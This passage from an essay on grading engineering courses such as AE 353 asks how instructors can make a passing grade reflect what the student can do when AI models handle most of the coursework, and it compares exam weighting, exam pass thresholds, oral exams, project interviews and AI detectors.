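A passing grade measures the student only if it depends on what the student adds. ChatGPT scored about 64 on the AE 353 projects by itself, so a student who handed in the same work would get the same score without showing any skill. A student who ran the simulator, replaced ChatGPT's invented settling time with a measured one, and reached 90 would have added about 26 points. As models improve, students have less room to show what they can add. If a model alone scores 97, the student can add at most 3 points, and the instructor needs a harder project.

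The choice of model also affects the mark, as the truss problems showed. Chirikov told Kapoor that students from wealthier families can afford more capable tools with fewer limits, and worries that this will give them an advantage with employers that has little to do with skill. Grades would then sort students by what they can pay, which doesn't help an employer find good engineers, so a fair test would have to give everyone the same model.

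Skill with AI also can't fully replace knowledge of the subject, because part of that skill is checking the output, which requires knowing the subject. An employer would therefore want to know how a candidate performs both with and without a model, but a single B on a transcript doesn't show either.

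## How can a course be graded so that a pass shows what the student can do?

Puthumanaillam and colleagues recommended more integrated projects and open-ended design problems, because ChatGPT did worst on the projects in fall 2024. This advice now looks dated, because MIT's committee on AI in teaching judged in August 2026 that models can give credible answers to almost any written assignment in MIT's undergraduate curriculum, including proofs and coding.

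The two positions rest on very different evidence. The Illinois researchers had ChatGPT's projects graded and found that they scored almost 17 points below the class average. The MIT committee held meetings and listening sessions for five months but reported no test in which a model's work was graded. Still, the committee is probably right about the code in AE 353's projects, because coding agents have become much better at designing controllers.

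The Illinois researchers also recommended that programming assignments emphasize robustness, optimization and making separate parts work together, and that exams require students to explain their reasoning and justify engineering decisions. The advice on programming has the same problem as the advice on projects, because it relies on weaknesses that models had in 2024. The advice on exams should last longer, because students in a supervised exam have to explain their reasoning without a model, however good models become.

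Co-author Bretl's version of AE 353 shows how quickly the value of projects as a test can change. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign syllabus for spring 2025 gave projects 60 percent of the grade and homework and exams 20 percent each. With those weights, ChatGPT's 2024 scores would have come to 74.6 and the class averages to 83.8, a gap of more than 9 points instead of under 3. But if a newer model earns 95 percent on the projects and homework, a student who hands in its work has 76 points, a C, before taking any exam.

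Projects may still be worth assigning for what they teach. *Empowering control engineering students through theory, implementation, and AI-assisted learning* (El-Kebir, Ornik and Bentsman, 2025) cites evidence that hands-on projects in control courses improve students' understanding and their confidence in applying theory to real systems. MIT's committee also wants more project work, combined with assessments that are less vulnerable to AI.

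### More weight on supervised exams

The simplest change is to make exams count for more. If a model earns c percent on the coursework and exams make up a share w of the grade, a student who hands in the model's work needs an exam average of

(60 − (1 − w)c) / w

to finish with 60. The table uses c = 95 and AE 353's grade scale.

| Share of grade from exams | Exam average needed to pass (60) | Exam average needed for a B− (80) |
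|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 65% |
| 70% | 45% | 74% |
| 80% | 51% | 76% |
| 100% | 60% | 80% |

Going from 50 to 70 percent makes a big difference to a student trying to pass, but 45 percent is still a low standard. Some courses have gone further. In spring 2026, closed-book paper exams made up 80 percent of the grade in one engineering course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

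MIT's committee objects to relying this heavily on exams. If homework and projects count for little, students have less reason to spend the many hours on them that they need to master the material. A timed exam also leaves little room for careful thought. An MIT degree has long signaled that graduates can solve difficult problems independently, and the committee worries that it would come to signal that they are good at "acing exams on paper." For example, an exam could not replace the gyroscope project in AE 353, because students can't find the limits of a controller from many starting positions in 50 minutes.

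Kästner, who teaches the Carnegie Mellon course in which agents can do every assignment, raises the further objection that research on teaching favors frequent, low-stakes assessments with feedback. Kästner studied in Germany, where a course typically had optional homework and one exam worth the whole grade, and recalls failure and dropout rates of 50 to 80 percent. Kästner therefore keeps many low-stakes assignments and accepts that some students will pass without learning much.

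Frequent supervised tests are a possible compromise. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory of computation course at the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Instead of attending lectures, students studied with AI and prepared worksheets, and they took a 30-minute closed-book test each week. The tests made up 30 percent of the grade and the final exam 70 percent, with no graded homework or projects.

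Writing that many tests would normally be too much work for one instructor, so AI agents drafted the tests and did the first round of marking, and the instructor checked the results. Of 273 answer-key entries, 10 later needed a substantive correction. The researchers estimate that the instructor would spend 4 to 5 hours a week on a later run of the course, compared with 7 to 10 hours for a traditional course, but they did not log the hours.

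Students seem to have accepted the format. The 18 who answered a survey gave an average rating of 5.5 out of 7 when asked whether they had learned more deeply. The researchers had no comparison group and don't claim that students learned more. The weekly tests did little to distinguish strong students from weak ones, because 80 percent of results reached the cap for full credit. The tests mainly gave students a reason to keep up with the course, and the final exam probably accounted for most of the differences in grades.

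Supervision doesn't help much if students can predict the questions. In *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026), a study of engineering students in India, one student uploaded lecture notes to ChatGPT, asked for the important questions and answers, and found that most of those questions came up in the exam. Another asked for answers whose length matched the number of marks. Students memorized answers before AI too, but a model lets them prepare those answers much faster. The final in AE 353 may have this weakness, since it reuses earlier problems.

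### A separate pass requirement for exams

An instructor can instead require a passing exam average in addition to a passing total. Suppose a student hands in a model's coursework, which scores 95 percent, and averages 48 percent on the exams, as the students who took Serrano's final at Brown did. If coursework and exams count equally, the total is 71.5 percent, a C−. If the course also requires at least 50 percent on the exams, the student fails regardless of the coursework score.

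Under this rule, good coursework marks can't make up for failing exam marks. Coursework still counts, because projects can decide whether a student who passes gets a C or an A. The instructor also doesn't have to find out who used a model.

The main drawback of a single threshold is that it makes luck more important. Suppose a student's exam average varies from one sitting to the next with a standard deviation of 8 points. A student whose true level is 55 would then miss a threshold of 50 about 27 percent of the time. If everyone may retake the exam once and keep the better score, that falls to 7 percent. But the retake also raises the probability that a student whose true level is 45 will pass, from 27 to 46 percent. Longer exams would reduce both kinds of error. Bretl's spring 2025 course allowed one retake of each exam, though it had no separate pass requirement.

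### Oral exams

In an oral exam, the examiner can ask follow-up questions, which isn't easy to do in a written exam. Asking why k has to be greater than 2, and then what happens if the motor is too weak, quickly shows whether a student has memorized a rule. Greenwood reports that Phil Gressman, a mathematics professor at the University of Pennsylvania, replaced a written final with individual oral exams in 2020 and has kept them, partly because they let him ask follow-up questions.

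*The Conversational Exam* (Barba and Stegner, 2026) gives the most detailed account from an engineering department. Barba taught engineering computation at George Washington University, including the linear algebra that AE 353 also relies on. In 2024, Barba welcomed AI into the course. Students pasted homework questions into a chatbot and resubmitted its answers until the auto-grader accepted them. Attendance and learning slumped.

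For their new exam, Barba and Stegner saw students in groups of five or six for half an hour. Each student drew a basic question from a bag and had two minutes to write the code on a shared screen while explaining it. Later, each drew a harder question and had three minutes. For every question, the instructors had prepared a hint, an easier version and a follow-up such as "How would this change if the matrix weren't symmetric?"

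They examined 58 students in ten sessions over two days. The average mark across the two times they ran the exam was about 80 percent. They concluded that the format works and that it was clear which students had engaged with the course. Their conclusion is an informed impression, but they did not compare the marks with those from a written exam or have a second team grade the same students.

The group format may save less labor than it appears to. Three staff members attended each of the ten half-hour sessions, which took 15 hours of staff time in total. One examiner could have examined each student individually for 15 minutes in 14.5 hours. The group format finishes sooner, lets students learn from each other's questions and may make them less anxious. But each student answers for only about five minutes, and the instructors also had to write 60 questions with all their variants.

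Two questions are also a small sample. A student who can answer half of the questions in each bag has a 25 percent chance of drawing two they can answer and a 25 percent chance of drawing two they can't. Some students reasonably complained that the random draw was unfair, though the hints and easier versions reduce the effect of luck. The grading scale also gives 25 points out of 100 to a student with the lowest rating in every category, so an average of 80 is somewhat less impressive than it looks.

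The largest trial took place at the University of California San Diego. Sandoval, Delson and colleagues report in *Improving Engineering Students’ Learning through Oral Exams* that they gave more than 7,000 oral exams to about 3,500 engineering students over three years. They conclude that carefully designed oral exams could increase motivation and learning, but this doesn't show how accurately the marks measure ability. UC San Diego also says that large classes will depend on training teaching assistants to give the exams, which makes consistent marking harder.

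Some students are at a disadvantage in any spoken exam. Hurst (*In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence*, 2026) points out that about 1 percent of adults stammer, and that marking schemes often reward "confident delivery" or prompt answers. Extra time doesn't solve this, because a student who knows the answer can still be unable to say it. A two-minute sand timer, like the one Barba and Stegner used, could be especially hard on such a student.

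Hurst recommends marking only the reasoning and evidence, which requires no extra resources and would improve oral exams for everyone. Another suggestion is to let students record a presentation and answer questions later in writing. This would be less secure than Hurst suggests, since a student at home could have a model write both the script and the answers.

### Projects followed by questions

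Instructors can also keep the projects and question students about them afterward. In AE 353, an instructor could ask a student which simulation run gave the settling time in their gyroscope report, or what would happen if the platform started at 60 degrees instead of 10. A student who had used an agent could answer if they had checked its work, but probably not if they had only submitted the files.

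Kästner's course uses this method for every assignment. It used to test understanding with written reflections, but Kästner could find no way to set them that a model couldn't handle, and replaced them with the 15-minute conversations. Students see example questions in advance and can prepare answers with a model, but they also have to answer follow-up questions, and someone who can do that has usually learned something. Students in *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* said that professors in India have used similar rules, with one telling a class, "Use whatever you want, but you should know it."

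In Kästner's course, the conversation is worth only 20 percent of an assignment's points, so a student who never passes it can still get up to 80 percent for work that an agent did. An instructor could make the assignment mark depend on understanding by giving no credit until the student passes the conversation. This rule would be fairly safe if students could retry without penalty, as they can in Kästner's course, because an honest student with a strict assistant would lose some time but no points.

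One round of conversations with Kästner's 100 to 170 students takes 25 to 43 hours of staff time, not counting retries. An AI examiner like the one in *Explain Your Code* could do more of the questioning, but students would then need supervision to stop them from getting answers from another model. Kästner writes that a Stanford computer science course is apparently testing the same approach in a controlled experiment this fall, which may provide better evidence.

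### Records of the work, and why not detectors

Instructors can also grade or inspect how the student did the work. MIT's committee suggests that students use software that saves earlier versions and submit the history with the assignment. If a report that normally takes hours appears within a few minutes, the instructor has a good reason to ask about it. The committee also suggests that students write early drafts by hand in class and meet regularly to show progress, which lets them get feedback before they finish.

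A version history takes very little work to collect, but it is weak evidence of learning. A student can retype a model's report over several evenings, or could presumably tell an agent to work in small steps. The history is most useful for finding questions to ask the student in conversation, such as why they changed q and r between two versions of a controller.

The committee recommends against relying on AI detectors. Detectors may identify a text that a model wrote entirely, but they are unlikely to detect that a model wrote only an outline or edited a section. Students can also disguise a model's writing with "humanizer" programs, which may improve as detectors do. Detectors also sometimes flag honest work, especially by students who are neurodivergent or whose first language isn't English.

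If 100 honest students each submit three reports in a semester, even a detector that wrongly flags only 1 percent of such reports will produce about three false alarms. MIT's disciplinary committee doesn't accept a detector's output alone as sufficient evidence, so the instructor would still need another way to find out what the student knows.

Limiting the number of A's wouldn't help much either, because it wouldn't change what a pass shows. Higher Ed Dive reports that Harvard will start limiting A's for undergraduates in fall 2027. MIT's committee advises against such limits because competition for scarce A's would give students another reason to use AI. Even with a limit, if the marks come from work a model can do, some of the A's will still go to students who didn't earn them.

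### Homework credit for completion

Borcherds, the Berkeley mathematician who gives credit for homework handed in on time, told the California Post that grading for correctness adds "a huge incentive" to use AI and "penalizes students for honesty." When homework is graded for correctness, a student who makes honest mistakes gets a lower mark than one who copies perfect answers. Borcherds calls his new policy "not a very good system," but doesn't have a better one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Fields Medal-winning UC Berkeley professor ends graded homework due to AI cheating*, he sees in-person exams as the only remaining solution.

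Completion credit lets students practice honestly without losing marks for wrong answers, but they can still copy a model's answers to save time. It also removes the little information the homework mark gave. If AE 353 gave every student all 20 points for completing the homework, a student who used a model to score 95 percent on the projects would need only 23 percent on the exams to pass, instead of 25.

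This change is small but goes in the wrong direction, so completion credit works best when it carries very little weight or when the course has a separate exam requirement. The instructor could then keep the homework on PrairieLearn, where students still see at once whether an answer is right, and use the exams to find out who learned from it.

### Exams with AI allowed

In spring 2026, AE 353 at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign dropped its ban on computational tools in the midterms. Students may use "all materials and tools," according to a note at the top of the revised syllabus.

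The note refers to a discussion in class but gives no reason. The syllabus as a whole allows changes for scheduling reasons, to measure students' success more accurately, or to improve learning. Ornik may have wanted the midterms to resemble engineering work, or thought the old rule was hard to enforce, but these are guesses.

It is also unclear whether "all tools" includes chatbots. The note doesn't mention AI, and the rules further down still forbid communication with the outside world. If the phrase covers only software such as Python, the change could improve the midterms, because students could work with the twelve state variables of a drone instead of a small matrix chosen for its tidy answer.

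If the rule does include chatbots, a model can help with everything except the final, which counts for 20 percent. A student whose model earned 95 percent on the homework, projects and midterms would have 76 points, a C, even with a zero on the final. The midterms would also be weak evidence of what the student can do unless the questions changed, because ChatGPT alone got almost 90 percent on them in 2024.

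An exam that allows AI measures the student only if the model does badly on it alone and a good student using the model does well. Questions that meet both conditions are hard to write for a 50-minute exam, and they may stop working when a better model comes out. Barba and Stegner avoided most of this problem by limiting what the AI could do. Their students could ask it to explain an error message or the documentation, but not to write code, and a staff member watched their shared screens, so the exam still mostly measured what students could do themselves.

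### Unaided skill and work with AI

The right choice among these methods depends on what the course is supposed to certify. MIT's committee rejects a single rule for all courses because AI defeats the purpose of some exercises and is part of professional practice in others. It also distinguishes first-year students, who are still building basic skills, from doctoral students who use AI to speed up work in a field they know well.

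*Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes an introductory AI course at the University of Washington Bothell, which had 46 students in spring 2026. The course has no exams, and the instructor expects students to use AI in all their work. AI may write the code, but students have to write their reflections in their own voice.

That may be a good way to teach people to build things with AI, but it is a weak way to certify what a student understands, because students can have a model write the reflections too. Kästner gave up written reflections for this reason. An instructor who wants to certify work done with AI still needs to watch the student do some of it or ask the student about it afterward.

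Other courses assess the two kinds of skill separately. In fall 2026, one course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign allows AI on homework and the project, where students must describe how they used it, but bans it on exams. The project also includes an in-person presentation.

A control course has good reasons to certify both what students can do with an agent and what they can do without one. Engineers will design controllers with agents, so it makes sense to let students practice this on ambitious projects. But an engineer who can't tell without help that a correction has the wrong sign, or that a settling time is far too short, will struggle to check the agent's design. A short supervised exam that every student has to pass can test these basic skills.

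With fairly small changes to its rules, AE 353 could make a pass show what the student can do. It already has in-person exams, and its students already have to answer the instructor's questions about their projects. The course would need to require a minimum exam score, keep chatbots out of at least one exam, and question every student instead of only some. The questioning would take the most staff time. For a class of 100 with three projects, 15-minute conversations would take 75 hours per semester, not counting retries.
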